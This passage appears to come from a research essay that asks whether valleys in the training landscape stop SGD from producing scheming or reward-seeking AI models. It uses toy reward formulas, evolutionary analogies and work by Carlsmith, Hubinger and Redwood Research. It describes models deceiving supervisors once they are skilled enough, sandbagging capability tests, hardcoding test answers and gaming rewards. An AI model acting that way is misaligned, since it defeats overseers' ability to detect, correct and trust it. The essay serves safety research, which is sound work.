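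The advantage of the neutral path depends on mutations being rare. With a mutation rate of one in a hundred, a valley of width two that lowers fitness by 30%, and ten neutral neighbours, V is only about 180. So the simulations of Østman and Adami, in which populations usually crossed the valley, do not contradict the theory.

The way populations cross fitness valleys does not carry over to SGD. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield contrast a population with a particle in an energy landscape, for which a barrier's height matters much more than its width. The particle has to be pushed uphill against the slope, but can then cross a plateau easily. A population can put a mutant at the bottom of a deep valley in one step, but the mutant then has difficulty surviving competition with fitter relatives. SGD is like the particle because it moves a single weight setting and the gradient opposes every step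 of the climb. Li and colleagues cite a result that, for a small step size η, the number of steps needed to jump between basins grows at least exponentially in 1/η. A population can easily cross a narrow, deep fitness valley, but the corresponding loss barrier stops SGD unless a single step is long enough to clear it.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use a similar name for a different obstacle. Suppose that y is the position along a path of zero loss and x the distance from it, and that the loss is ½g(y)x². Noise of strength T keeps x² at about T/g on average. The slope along the path is ½g′(y)x², which averages to ½Tg′/g, so the weights are pushed toward smaller g, where the path is flatter. In the long run, the time spent at each point is proportional to 1/√g. (The formula that Di Carlo and colleagues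 give lacks the factor of ½, which makes the push twice as strong.)

This effect multiplies across dimensions. If 100 directions across the path are each 10% steeper in the middle than at the ends, the weights spend about 117 times (1.1^50) less time in the middle. Extra dimensions can therefore remove a barrier and still leave a path that noisy training avoids.

Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and joined them by paths, using the method of Draxler's group. The loss was often lower along a path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply in the interior. When they started SGD at points along the path and confined it to the path, it moved back toward the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. It moved faster with smaller batches and larger step sizes, as one would expect if noise drives the movement.

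The experiment measures the push along only one path. When SGD was not constrained to that path, it moved off in other directions, so it would not necessarily have returned to the endpoint. The path search also minimised only loss, not curvature, so a flatter path may exist.

Evolution has a similar obstacle, so in both fields a connection can exist but rarely be used. If a thin strand of genotypes joins two dense parts of a neutral network, a large population will seldom be found on the strand, because most mutants there die.

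### Common phenotypes and simple functions

Both processes also favour outcomes that take up more of the space. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) argued that a population finds common phenotypes first, and that the time to discover a phenotype is roughly inversely proportional to the share of genotypes that produce it. Among RNA sequences of 30 bases containing only G and C, the average common shape has about 120 times as many sequences as the average rare one. A single mutant with a small fitness advantage s spreads with a probability of about 2s, so if a common shape would raise fitness by 1% and a rare one by 10%, the rare shape is ten times as likely to spread once it appears. But the common shape appears about 120 times as often, so it takes over first about twelve times out of thirteen.

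Mingard, Rees and colleagues made the corresponding argument for neural networks in 2025, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, with weights in place of genotypes and functions in place of phenotypes. Random weights produce simple functions much more often than complicated ones, and this bias helps to explain why trained networks do well on new data. Louis is an author of both papers.

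The bias can be calculated exactly for a single neuron. Let a and b be inputs of +1 or −1, and let the neuron output yes if w₁a + w₂b + c is positive, with all three weights drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Six functions don't depend on both inputs: always yes, always no, and the four that copy or reverse one input. Each of these has a probability of 10.8%. Eight functions depend on both inputs, such as yes only if both are +1, and each has a probability of 4.4%. The neuron can't compute the remaining two, which are yes only if the inputs are the same and yes only if they differ.

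Noise in SGD may add to the bias. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which this noise pulled weights toward zero and made neurons vanish or become redundant, leaving a simpler network inside the larger one. The evolutionary models above have no equivalent pull, and common phenotypes prevail in them only because mutation produces them more often.

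The volume of a function in weight space is still an imperfect guide to what training finds. Let a stand for a cow's shape and b for grass, and suppose the training data contain only cows on grass and other animals without it. Four of the neuron's functions fit these data, and 71% of the random-weight neurons that fit them use only one of the two cues. But gradient training from zero weights always gives the cues equal weight, as in the previous section's example, so the starting point matters more than the volume for this neuron. Mingard's group found that predictions based on random weights agreed closely with the outcomes of SGD when networks learned yes-or-no functions of several inputs, so volume and training often favor the same functions.

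## The argument that a valley keeps training from producing training gaming

People who expect a valley to keep training from producing training gamers disagree about where it lies. Some think it comes before a model develops the long-term goal that scheming requires, and others think it comes before a model first succeeds in deceiving a supervisor. The location matters because a valley that keeps models from scheming may not keep them from seeking reward for its own sake.

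### Why a slightly longer goal doesn't pay

The most confident version of the argument is about deceptive alignment, a common name for scheming. One defender estimates a less than 1% chance that it will emerge by default in the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, largely because they think training is unlikely to give a model a long-term goal early enough. Carlsmith estimates about 25%, but for a model that already pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

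The argument assumes that developers will keep training models roughly as they do now, first to predict text (pretraining) and then on human feedback about many tasks. Suppose a model works in one-day episodes and oversight will end in 200 days. The model's goal is to collect gold coins, but training rewards it for following instructions, which sometimes means leaving coins alone. If its goal covers only today's coins, it scores 90 points out of 100. Each further day the goal covers lowers the score by 0.1 points, because the model spends effort on coins that don't count toward the current reward.

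Deception becomes worthwhile to the model only when it cares more about what it can get after oversight ends than about what it can get before. If it cares equally about every day up to its horizon, this happens when the horizon reaches 400 days, by which point its reward has fallen to 50. With a longer horizon, it behaves perfectly until oversight ends, and its reward jumps to 100. At every horizon below 400 days, the gradient points toward a shorter one, so SGD would not lengthen the horizon.

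The argument looks strongest for pretraining. The score for each word depends on the prediction of that word, so a model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now for the sake of a later one. A pretraining run also covers a large part of the internet, so a model that understood its situation would expect oversight to last a very long time, and only an extremely long-term goal would make it worth waiting.

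Understanding the training process doesn't help by itself either. Let s measure how well a model understands its training and h how far its goal reaches, with both starting at zero. Suppose gaming adds Gsh to the reward and a longer-reaching goal subtracts ch. The slope of the reward with respect to h is Gs − c, which is −c at the start. The slope with respect to s is Gh, which is zero at the start. Each property can raise the reward only if the other is present, so the gradient at the start doesn't lead toward either.

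But if s rises above c/G for some unrelated reason, a longer goal becomes an advantage. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, a post that draws on the arguments of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives such a reason. Some of the text a model learns to predict is about SGD, so the model will learn how training works whether or not this helps it to deceive anyone. Defenders of the valley answer that hardly any internet text tells a model that it is itself in training. That is fair, but a capable text model might already be close to situational awareness, an understanding of its own place in the training process. Carlsmith suggests this in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, because such a model already has most of the general knowledge it needs.

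This reply works against the formula, where the benefit of gaming grows gradually. It works less well against the coin example, where a model that understands its training perfectly still gains nothing from a slightly longer goal. A partial understanding can even make a model perform worse, as the post based on Hubinger's arguments acknowledges. If most of the images in a data set are cats, a model might conclude that answering "cat" earns reward, and do worse by acting on that than by pursuing its original goal.

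For the later stage of training, the argument depends on the order in which a model acquires concepts and goals. A model pretrained on much of the internet has a concept of following instructions within ethical limits before it has any strong goals of its own, so when training on human feedback begins, SGD can attach the model's goals to that concept. A model that aims to do what it best understands the developers to want has no reason to hide its goal. If its understanding is flawed, it loses reward wherever the flaw affects its behavior, and training corrects the flaw.

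Scheming requires a model that already has a separate goal, such as making paperclips, by the time it understands what the developers want. It also requires training tasks on which that goal and the developers' goal lead to different behaviour, since otherwise the model would have no reason to pretend. But until the model can pretend, training on those tasks penalises the separate goal.

But that correction may be slow. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* points out that if the model's goal already agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, improving it further brings only a hundredth of the original benefit, while the model's understanding of its training keeps growing. Developers can add tasks chosen to expose the remaining differences, but the model can also earn more reward on those tasks by better understanding what developers want, and a schemer can do this too. The outcome therefore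 depends on how quickly training corrects the goal compared with how quickly the model's understanding grows, and neither side has measured these speeds.

Human raters also sometimes reward false or harmful answers, and some of these errors are predictable. A model that understands well what earns high ratings would score better by aiming at ratings than at the developers' intentions. The argument from long-term goals is compatible with this, because it is only about scheming and excludes models that optimise directly for reward, however manipulative they become.

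### Clumsy manipulation

A different argument, if it worked, would rule out both schemers and reward-seekers that manipulate their supervisors. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects an AI takeover eventually if developers simply train more and more powerful agents on varied tasks with human feedback, even if they test for bad behaviour and train against it. In the *Appendices* to her essay on the blog Cold Takes, she says one thing that would change her mind is a stronger case that gradient descent favours benign behaviour enough to outweigh the higher reward for gaming.

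One answer is that a model has to be a clumsy manipulator before it can become a skilled one. SGD moves through the weights in small steps, and a model's measured abilities, including its ability to manipulate people, change roughly continuously with the weights. So before a model can fool careful supervisors, it has to pass through a stage where it can fool only careless ones. Developers can heavily penalize manipulation at this stage by setting traps, testing the model with cases designed to tempt it, and including careful supervisors at random. If a clumsy manipulator gets less reward than an untrained model, SGD will never get past this stage. When the argument first appeared, hardly anyone was taking these measures.

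Suppose honest work earns 5 points and an untrained model earns 0. Successful manipulation earns 10, and a failed attempt loses 10. A model that manipulates at every opportunity and succeeds with probability q earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. It does worse than an untrained model until q reaches ½, and worse than an honest one until q reaches ¾. On this route, reward drops deeply between honest work and skilled manipulation.

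The random careful supervisors can make even skilled manipulation score lower than honest work. If they handle 30% of the episodes, always catch manipulation, and look the same to the model as the other supervisors, a model that always fools the others succeeds only 70% of the time and earns 4 points. There is then no higher-reward state beyond the drop, so the supervision is what prevents manipulation, not the valley. The valley matters only if supervision is good enough to catch clumsy manipulators but not skilled ones.

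Two replies accept that ability is continuous. The first is that a continuous curve can still be very steep. If a small change in the weights takes q from 0.1 to 0.9, SGD might cross that range in a few steps, leaving the penalties little time to act. Steep changes are more likely in models with memory, which learn a lot between weight updates. But I would be surprised if a single gradient step made a model much more capable, and I know of no measurement of how steep the curve for manipulation is.

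The second reply seems to me more damaging, because it removes the drop altogether. A model can have an ability without using it. A model that aims at reward might become good at planning, understanding people and persuading them through ordinary work. It might learn to persuade, for example, by correcting people's misunderstandings of difficult scientific subjects, which developers are happy to reward. From time to time it considers deceiving its supervisors and correctly concludes that it would probably get caught. Once its skills are good enough, it concludes that it would probably succeed, and it deceives them.

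With the numbers above, this model earns 5 points while q is below ¾ and 20q − 10 after that, so its reward never falls. The developers never see the clumsy manipulator they were waiting to punish. Throughout, SGD improves the relevant skills because they are useful for honest work.

The reply assumes that the model already aims at reward, which the original argument was meant to rule out. But the original argument gives no reason why training couldn't produce that aim. A model that seeks reward while it is still bad at deception can get it by doing its job well, so a penalty on manipulation doesn't affect it. The reply also assumes that the model has some foresight, since a model that misjudged its skills would be caught and penalized. If the reply is right, developers could get a warning before any deception took place, provided they could read the model's reasoning well enough to see it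 reject deception only because it was too risky.

### Changing a goal by small steps

Carlsmith's version is narrower. He distinguishes two ways a model could come to have a goal that reaches beyond the episode. Training might produce the goal for reasons unrelated to gaming, and the model might later realise that gaming serves it. Or SGD might create the goal because having it makes the model game its training and so earn more reward. He thinks SGD's reliance on small steps is a relatively strong objection to the second possibility, but it has little force against the first.

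The second story begins with a model that has just come to understand its training, but whose goal doesn't yet earn the maximum reward. In one of Hubinger's examples, as Carlsmith describes it, the model cares about gold coins in the current episode. SGD makes what Hubinger calls "one simple change" by dropping the time limit, so the model cares about gold coins over all time and starts to scheme. The new goal takes fewer words to describe than the old one. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* similarly argues that caring about something everywhere is simpler than caring about it only in some situations.

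SGD can fail to reach even a goal that is simple to state if the small changes that lead to it don't each raise reward. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family, and asks whether a tiny adjustment to the strength of his synapses could make him devote himself to the distant future. This seems unlikely, partly because more than one separate "goal" in his brain would have to change. In some accounts of scheming, a model is a general engine for achieving goals, with a slot that holds the current goal. If models are built that way, changing the goal in the slot redirects everything else; otherwise, SGD also has to build the reasoning that leads from the new goal to training gaming.

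Hubinger's view looks more plausible if training changes how much the model cares about the future rather than how far ahead it looks. Suppose the model values each coin after the episode at a fraction m of a coin now, with m starting at zero. By gaming, it gives up 10 coins in this episode for a one-in-a-thousand chance of later collecting 100 million coins. The expected later gain is worth 100,000m coins now, which exceeds 10 once m is above 0.0001. This is a tiny change, whereas the horizon in the earlier coin example had to grow to 400 days. The slope at m = 0 still doesn't favour the change, because the model behaves the same until m passes the threshold, but the distance is so short that ordinary SGD noise might cover it.

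This calculation supports Hubinger's argument only if something like m exists in the weights and the model already has the reasoning to act on it. So I think the disagreement is mostly about how models represent their goals, which nobody can yet reliably determine from the weights. Carlsmith also doesn't think he can rule out a suitable series of small steps, partly because there are so many dimensions.

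Carlsmith therefore asks which goal SGD would reach if small steps were no obstacle. Once the model understands its training, it could represent several goals that would earn the maximum reward. It could aim at what the developers intended, at reward itself, at some other goal that happens to match the reward in training, or at a long-term goal that motivates scheming. In his "nearest max-reward goal" story, SGD picks the goal that takes the least change to reach, and that goal is a schemer's.

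The main reason to expect this is that almost any goal might lead to scheming if it is ambitious and long-term enough, so one such goal is probably close to wherever the model starts. But earlier training has already pushed the model toward the intended goal. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins and it has learned to collect round gold things in each episode, the smallest correction may be to make it pursue gold coins instead, without extending its goal beyond the episode. Leaving aside the question of small steps, Carlsmith considers the number of possible schemers' goals a fairly strong but not decisive reason for worry.

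### Goals that arise without gaming

None of this applies if the model acquires its long-term goal for another reason. A model trained to solve mathematics problems may come to want the problem solved, no matter when. A model that doesn't know other episodes exist may come to want gold coins over all time, since that goal gets as much reward in training as wanting them only in the current episode. Carlsmith thinks goals may not have time limits by default, because ignoring later consequences takes extra work. Once such a model understands its situation, it can begin to game its training without any change to its goal. The steps toward that goal don't have to raise reward by making the model better at gaming, so there may be no drop in reward.

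Training still puts some pressure against these goals. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem will get a low score if it spends them writing a letter urging future generations to solve it. Developers can also add tasks that offer more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalise the model for accepting. This works only while the model doesn't understand its situation, because a model that does may refuse the trade, expecting to get more coins by keeping its goal unchanged. Developers may also fail to think of the right tasks, or not notice when the model starts to understand.

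Carlsmith also describes a mixed case in which small steps are less of a problem. One of a model's many drives, such as long-term curiosity, might lead it to game its training occasionally. Because the machinery for gaming already exists and earns reward when the model uses it, SGD can strengthen it a little at a time. For a valley to prevent this, reward would have to fall before that drive first appeared, and strengthening the drive afterwards need not lower reward.

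### Seeking reward and scheming

Small steps and long waits do little to keep training from producing a model that seeks reward within the episode. If a model that knows what earns reward starts to care slightly more about reward, it will choose reward in a few more of the cases where its goals conflict, and its score will rise immediately. At least on this simple picture, small steps toward reward-seeking raise the score, whereas scheming raises it only after several things are in place.

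Recent writing treats reward-seeking as more likely than scheming. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, groups models that seek reward with models that seek closely related things, such as having their current action reinforced or being deployed. It argues that a schemer needs extra reasoning, roughly that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If training never requires the model to check that condition, the machinery for doing so may degrade, leaving a model that just seeks reward. This would protect against scheming without any valley, because both models perform about equally well in training.

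However, developers can push in the other direction. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed environment and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode has little reason to refuse. But if developers train against the behaviour they find, they may get a model that no longer believes the tests, one that gives up reward now in order to be deployed, or a schemer. Penalties like those in the argument about clumsy manipulators lower the reward only for visible misbehaviour.

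The 2026 evidence also weighs against the idea of a valley before reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. The report describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. A model could learn these tricks one at a time without aiming at reward in general, so they don't prove that training gamers exist. But they show that training can reward clumsy versions of such behaviour, and the argument about clumsy manipulators depends on developers preventing that.

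A model that seeks reward might also acquire a long-term goal after training. Redwood Research worries that one copy of a deployed model, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, could adopt such a goal and pass it on to other copies through shared notes or memory. This need not change the weights. A drop in reward along the way would not prevent it, because SGD plays no part in the change.

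## Whether the valley argument survives connected low-loss regions

Carlsmith appeals to the number of dimensions twice. He first suggests that if SGD prefers one kind of model, it may "find a way" to that model because such a large space contains a route there, and that with enough training the route no longer matters. He later gives the same reason for not ruling out that small steps could turn an ordinary model into a schemer. He doesn't analyse the idea, but the work on genotypes and trained networks can be used to test it. An extra dimension removes some valleys completely but leaves others unchanged.

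### Awareness first, goals later

Take the formula from the previous section for the reward that gaming brings, with numbers filled in:

R = 4hs − h.

As before, h is the reach of the model's goal and s is its situational awareness, and both run from 0 to 1. R is the model's reward minus that of an ordinary model. An ordinary model has h = s = 0 and R = 0, and a complete schemer has h = s = 1 and R = 3.

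If the two traits grow together, R = 4t² − t, where t is the value of both. R falls to −1/16 at t = 1/8 and returns to zero at t = 1/4. If the goal length h grows first, R falls to −1. If awareness s grows first, R stays at zero until s reaches 1 and then rises steadily to 3 as h grows. The model doesn't need full awareness, because lengthening the goal increases R once s exceeds 1/4. So no valley separates the start from the end, although the diagonal path alone would suggest one.

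Now suppose that awareness has a cost of its own:

R = 4hs − h − 0.5s = 4(h − 1/8)(s − 1/4) − 1/8.

Both brackets are negative at the start and positive at the end, so any continuous route must take at least one of them through zero, where R is −1/8. Every route therefore dips to −1/8 or lower, and the best routes go no lower. One of them raises s to 1/4, lengthens the goal while R stays at −1/8, and then raises s the rest of the way.

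In general, if a unit of h lowers reward by a, a unit of s lowers it by b, and a unit of each together adds G, the valley is ab/G deep (as long as a and b are both smaller than G). The valley therefore disappears if either awareness or a long-term goal carries no penalty. If the penalty for awareness is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the valley is 0.0025 deep, and almost 3 points of reward lie beyond it.

If the first step towards awareness leaves the loss unchanged, there is no valley, but SGD won't necessarily take that step, because the gradient at the start still doesn't favour awareness. As with the cow classifier, SGD's noise doesn't help much either if awareness changes none of the model's outputs in training. If s nevertheless drifts at random in steps of 0.001, it takes about 62,500 steps to reach 1/4. If awareness also slightly increases reward on other tasks, steps of the same size all go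 in the same direction, and s reaches 1/4 in 250 steps.

Awareness that helps on other tasks is therefore better than awareness that has no effect on the loss, because the gradient leads SGD to the point where a longer-term goal starts to help. Awareness probably does help on other tasks, since a model that understands how programmers test code will write code that passes more tests. But awareness may hurt performance at first, as with the model that answers "cat" to every picture, and the sign of b could change during training.

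### What an extra dimension has to do

Adding a dimension never deepens a valley, because every old route is still available. It makes the valley shallower only if it offers a way to avoid one of the costs. Suppose awareness costs 0.5 because it needs machinery of its own, and let u measure how far the machinery that the model has built for other work can do the same job. Then

R = 4hs − h − 0.5s(1 − u).

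Raising u first doesn't increase the loss, and once u is 1, raising awareness doesn't either. Adding dimensions unrelated to awareness or goals, even a million of them, would leave the valley unchanged.

More dimensions give more possible routes around a valley, but how much they help depends on whether those routes fail independently. In the random landscape they do. If there are 10,000 possible routes and each avoids a drop with probability 0.001, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000. But if every route has to begin by lengthening the model's goal, and there is a 50% chance that this lowers reward, the chance that at least one route works is at most 50%, however many routes there are.

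Carlsmith runs into the same problem when he asks whether the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward is likely to be a schemer's. He argues that schemers' goals are so common that one is probably close by, just as the restaurant nearest Bob's house is probably Chinese if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles. In a footnote he adds that the argument is weaker if all the Chinese restaurants are in one neighbourhood. Schemers' goals may be clustered in this way because they all extend beyond the episode, so a model that cares only about the episode would need the same kind of change to acquire any of them.

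Some extra dimensions make matters worse, namely those that all have to change together. Carlsmith thinks that a trained model may have no single goal that SGD could edit, only a tangle of heuristics, habits of attention and impulses that point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the model already has full awareness, so that R = 3h and a longer goal pays from the start. Now split h into ten parts, each with a tenth of the cost, and suppose that gaming pays only to the extent that all ten have changed:

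R = 4h₁h₂···h₁₀ − (h₁ + h₂ + ··· + h₁₀)/10.

For a given average t of the ten parts, their product is largest when they are equal, so R is at most 4t¹⁰ − t. Every route from 0 to 1 takes the average through every value in between, including t = 0.66, where R can't be higher than about −0.6. Splitting the goal into ten parts therefore creates a valley 0.6 deep where there was none. With two parts the valley would be 1/16 deep, and with very many its depth would approach 1. Making the reward depend on the product is a harsh assumption, because there would be no valley if each part contributed its own share of the reward. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a large language model.

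### Levels that no route can avoid

The same reasoning works for any quantity that changes continuously with the weights. Let q be a model's skill at manipulating its supervisors, and suppose it is 0.1 at the start of a route and 0.9 at the end. Somewhere on the route, q must be 0.5. In a space of a million weights, the points where q is 0.5 typically form a surface of 999,999 dimensions that separates models with lower q from models with higher q. If reward is low everywhere on this surface, every route from one side to the other crosses a valley, however many weights the model has. The determinants in the linear networks described earlier create barriers of this kind.

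The argument about clumsy manipulators needs such a surface. In the earlier example, a model that manipulates at every opportunity earns 20q − 10 points on average, compared with 5 for honest work, so reward does look low at middling skill. But reward also depends on how often the model uses its skill. If it manipulates in a fraction u of cases and works honestly in the rest, it earns

5(1 − u) + u(20q − 10) = 5 + 20qu − 15u.

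At q = 0.5 this is 5 − 5u, which is low only if u is large. The surface therefore has a gap at u = 0, and the model from the previous section gets through it by building up the skill first and using it later. Apart from the constant 5, this is the two-trait formula again, with skill in place of awareness and no penalty for having the skill.

To close the gap, developers would have to penalize unused skill. If full skill carried a 1-point penalty even when the model never used it, the valley would be 15 × 1/20 = 0.75 points deep. That would be hard to arrange, since much of the same skill also earns reward in honest work. Developers would also need to measure a skill that the model isn't displaying. They could ask it to manipulate a volunteer, but the model could fail on purpose to hide the skill.

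The gap would also close if practice were the only way for a model to learn manipulation, since q could not then rise while u was zero. But a complete beginner that tries manipulation in 1% of cases loses only 0.15 points on average, compared with 15 if it tries every time. The valley's depth is therefore roughly proportional to how often the model practises. It protects well if learning to manipulate takes constant practice, but poorly if occasional attempts or honest persuasion are enough to teach the skill.

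### Connected sets of policies

*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves a theorem that seems to directly support the idea that SGD can find a way around valleys. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A superlevel set, the counterpart for reward of the sublevel sets described earlier, contains every policy that earns at least a given reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this set is in one piece for any level of reward, so a path without a valley joins any two policies.

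The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the policy must have access to the current state, and every policy must keep visiting every state. The policy can be a table with separate adjustable probabilities for each state, or a neural network whose first layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are states and whose later layers get steadily narrower.

In each state, the path mixes the two policies with weights that depend on how often each policy visits that state. Zeng and colleagues show that the mixture then takes each action in each state at a rate that is the weighted average of the two policies' rates, so its reward is the weighted average too. If an honest policy earns 5 and a gaming one earns 8, a policy on the path earns 5 + 3α, where α is the gaming policy's share and runs from 0 to 1. In tasks with separate episodes, this amounts to picking one of the two policies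 at random before each episode.

It matters that the policy can see the state. Suppose a task has two steps with a choice of left or right at each, and that left-left earns 1, right-right earns 1.1, and anything else earns nothing. A policy that remembers its first choice can go right with probability α and then repeat whatever it did, which earns 1 + 0.1α. A policy without a memory has to make the choices separately. If it goes right with probability p at the first step and r at the second, it earns

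(1 − p)(1 − r) + 1.1pr = 1 − p − r + 2.1pr.

This has the form of the two-trait reward with two costs of 1, so the reward drops by at least 1/2.1, or about 0.48, somewhere along every route from left-left to right-right. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether superlevel sets can be disconnected when a policy sees only part of the state, as happens in a related problem in control theory. This small task shows that they can be, at least for policies without memory.

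The path is also the same whatever the reward function is, so where the theorem applies, no choice of reward can put a valley between two policies. A penalty on manipulation changes only which policy scores higher, and so which way the path slopes. The argument about clumsy manipulators doesn't apply to this path, because the policies along it manipulate skilfully in 1% of episodes, then in 2%, and so on, but never clumsily. A table can do this because each of its entries can change without affecting the others, whereas a network has to build the skill into weights that it also uses for everything else. Since the rewards alone do not create a valley, any valley would have to come from the way the network stores its behaviour.

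This restriction would not apply to a wide enough network, but no language model is nearly that wide. A language model's state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 125 trillion texts of three tokens, so the first layer would need 250 trillion neurons for those alone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is impractical when there are many states.

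Even where the theorem holds, the gradient need not follow the path. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a volcano-shaped function,

g(x, y) = −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²).

The set of points above any given height is a disc or a ring, so it is always connected. The slope is still zero at the centre of the crater, where the height is 0 and the rim is at 4. This trap is mild, because the slope leads uphill after any nudge. Connected superlevel sets exclude the trap that worried Wright, a lower peak with worse points on all sides, because such a peak would be a separate piece of the set at its own height. They don't exclude level ground or slopes too slight to follow.

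A slight slope can make training very slow. Suppose a single weight x sets the probability p that a model games an episode, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and that gaming earns a reward of 8 and honest work earns 5. The slope of the expected reward is 3p(1 − p), so reward rises with x everywhere. With a step size of 1, p reaches one half in fewer than 40 steps if it starts at one in a hundred, but takes about 333,000 steps if it starts at one in a million. In practice it could take longer, because reinforcement learning estimates the slope from the model's own behavior, and a model that almost never games an episode produces almost no examples of gaming to reinforce.

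### Paths between models that already do well

Mode connectivity in neural networks has a different limitation, which is that its endpoints have low loss by definition. Lubana and colleagues, for example, call a setting of the weights a minimizer only if its loss on the data is below some small threshold. In the two-trait example the ordinary model earns 0 and the schemer earns 3, so the ordinary model is not a mode. The experiments on curved paths therefore don't cover the move from one to the other, which is the part of training that the valley argument is about.

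The experiments are more relevant to a later stage, when a model that does what its developers intended and a schemer could both be earning the maximum reward. If language models resemble image classifiers in this respect, a curved path of nearly constant reward probably joins the two. A barrier may still remain on the straight line between them, as it did between classifiers with different mechanisms. If developers add tasks on which the two models behave differently, the path may no longer be level. Noisy training might avoid even a level path, for the entropic reasons described earlier.

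### Locked out and locked in

Connected low-loss regions would make it harder to argue that training can't reach a schemer or that it can't leave one. Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming usually assume a schemer appears early in training and then locks itself in. If a path of constant loss leads away from the schemer, even a slight bias in SGD could matter more than which model came first.

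Carlsmith describes how SGD could turn a schemer into a reward-seeker or the reverse. Because a schemer has to do extra reasoning that a reward-seeker avoids, SGD might build a schemer first and slowly turn it into a reward-seeker. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, and if SGD favours simplicity enough, the reward-seeker might come first and turn into a schemer. He suspects that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal, but he isn't sure that either matters much. For most of his argument he assumes that neither change happens.

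Whether SGD follows a slight preference for one model over another depends on how level the path between them is. Let k be the share of its scheming machinery that a model still has, and suppose the full machinery lowers reward by 0.01 points, so that reward is 10 − 0.01k. SGD will then gradually remove the machinery. Now suppose that models in between also work a little less well, which subtracts another 0.08k(1 − k). The schemer gets 9.99, the model without the machinery gets 10, and the one halfway between gets 9.975. Removing a little of the machinery now lowers reward, so the schemer stays as it is. The same dip, about 0.025 deep from the other side, stops the model without the machinery from becoming a schemer. The small rises in loss on the curved paths between image classifiers might be enough to outweigh a preference of this size.

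The symmetry breaks down when one model earns much more than the other. In the version of the two-trait example where awareness lowers reward, an ordinary model loses 0.125 points on the best route to scheming, while the schemer, which earns 2.5, would lose more than 2.6 on the way back. The schemer stays there mostly because of its high reward, not the valley. If developers improve their supervision until gaming earns less than honest work, the slope reverses and an open path helps the developers.

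This assumes that the schemer's behaviour gives training something to correct. A schemer that does what its developers want on every training task earns full reward, so better supervision of those tasks wouldn't change it. Carlsmith adds that SGD's biases determine the outcome only if the model can't influence how training changes it, which is known as gradient hacking. Scheming also won't necessarily stay rare just because it has no advantage in training. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between how a specially prepared model behaved when monitored and when unmonitored, although the reward didn't favour that gap.

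### Awareness in recent training runs

In training runs described in 2026, models' awareness of tests and rewards rose by degrees, though not steadily. OpenAI reported in March that its model o3 remarked on being tested in 2% of its answers on tests of good behaviour at the start of a stretch of reinforcement learning, and in 20.6% by the end. That training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no such tests. According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model was also more likely late in this training than early on to follow a hint about reward over a direct instruction, though the released o3 was less likely to. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) examined an open model stage by stage. Remarks about being tested appeared in about 1.2% of its reasoning at the end of pretraining. They were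 common while it learned from example answers, many of which already contained them, and rare after it had trained on preferences between answers. They then increased unevenly by about half during reinforcement learning. No valley kept awareness out of these models, and OLMo 3 seems to have picked up much of it by imitating its examples. OpenAI also saw very little successful reward hacking over the same stretch of o3's training, so the model was reasoning about reward well before it gained much by doing so. That order avoids the valley in the two-trait example. But an average can rise smoothly even if some steps lowered reward, and these figures count only the awareness that models put into words. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also comments that nobody can yet tell whether o3 seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Models may behave differently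 in graded episodes* argues that many of the bad habits seen in current models are reflexes left over from training, with no flexible pursuit of reward behind them.
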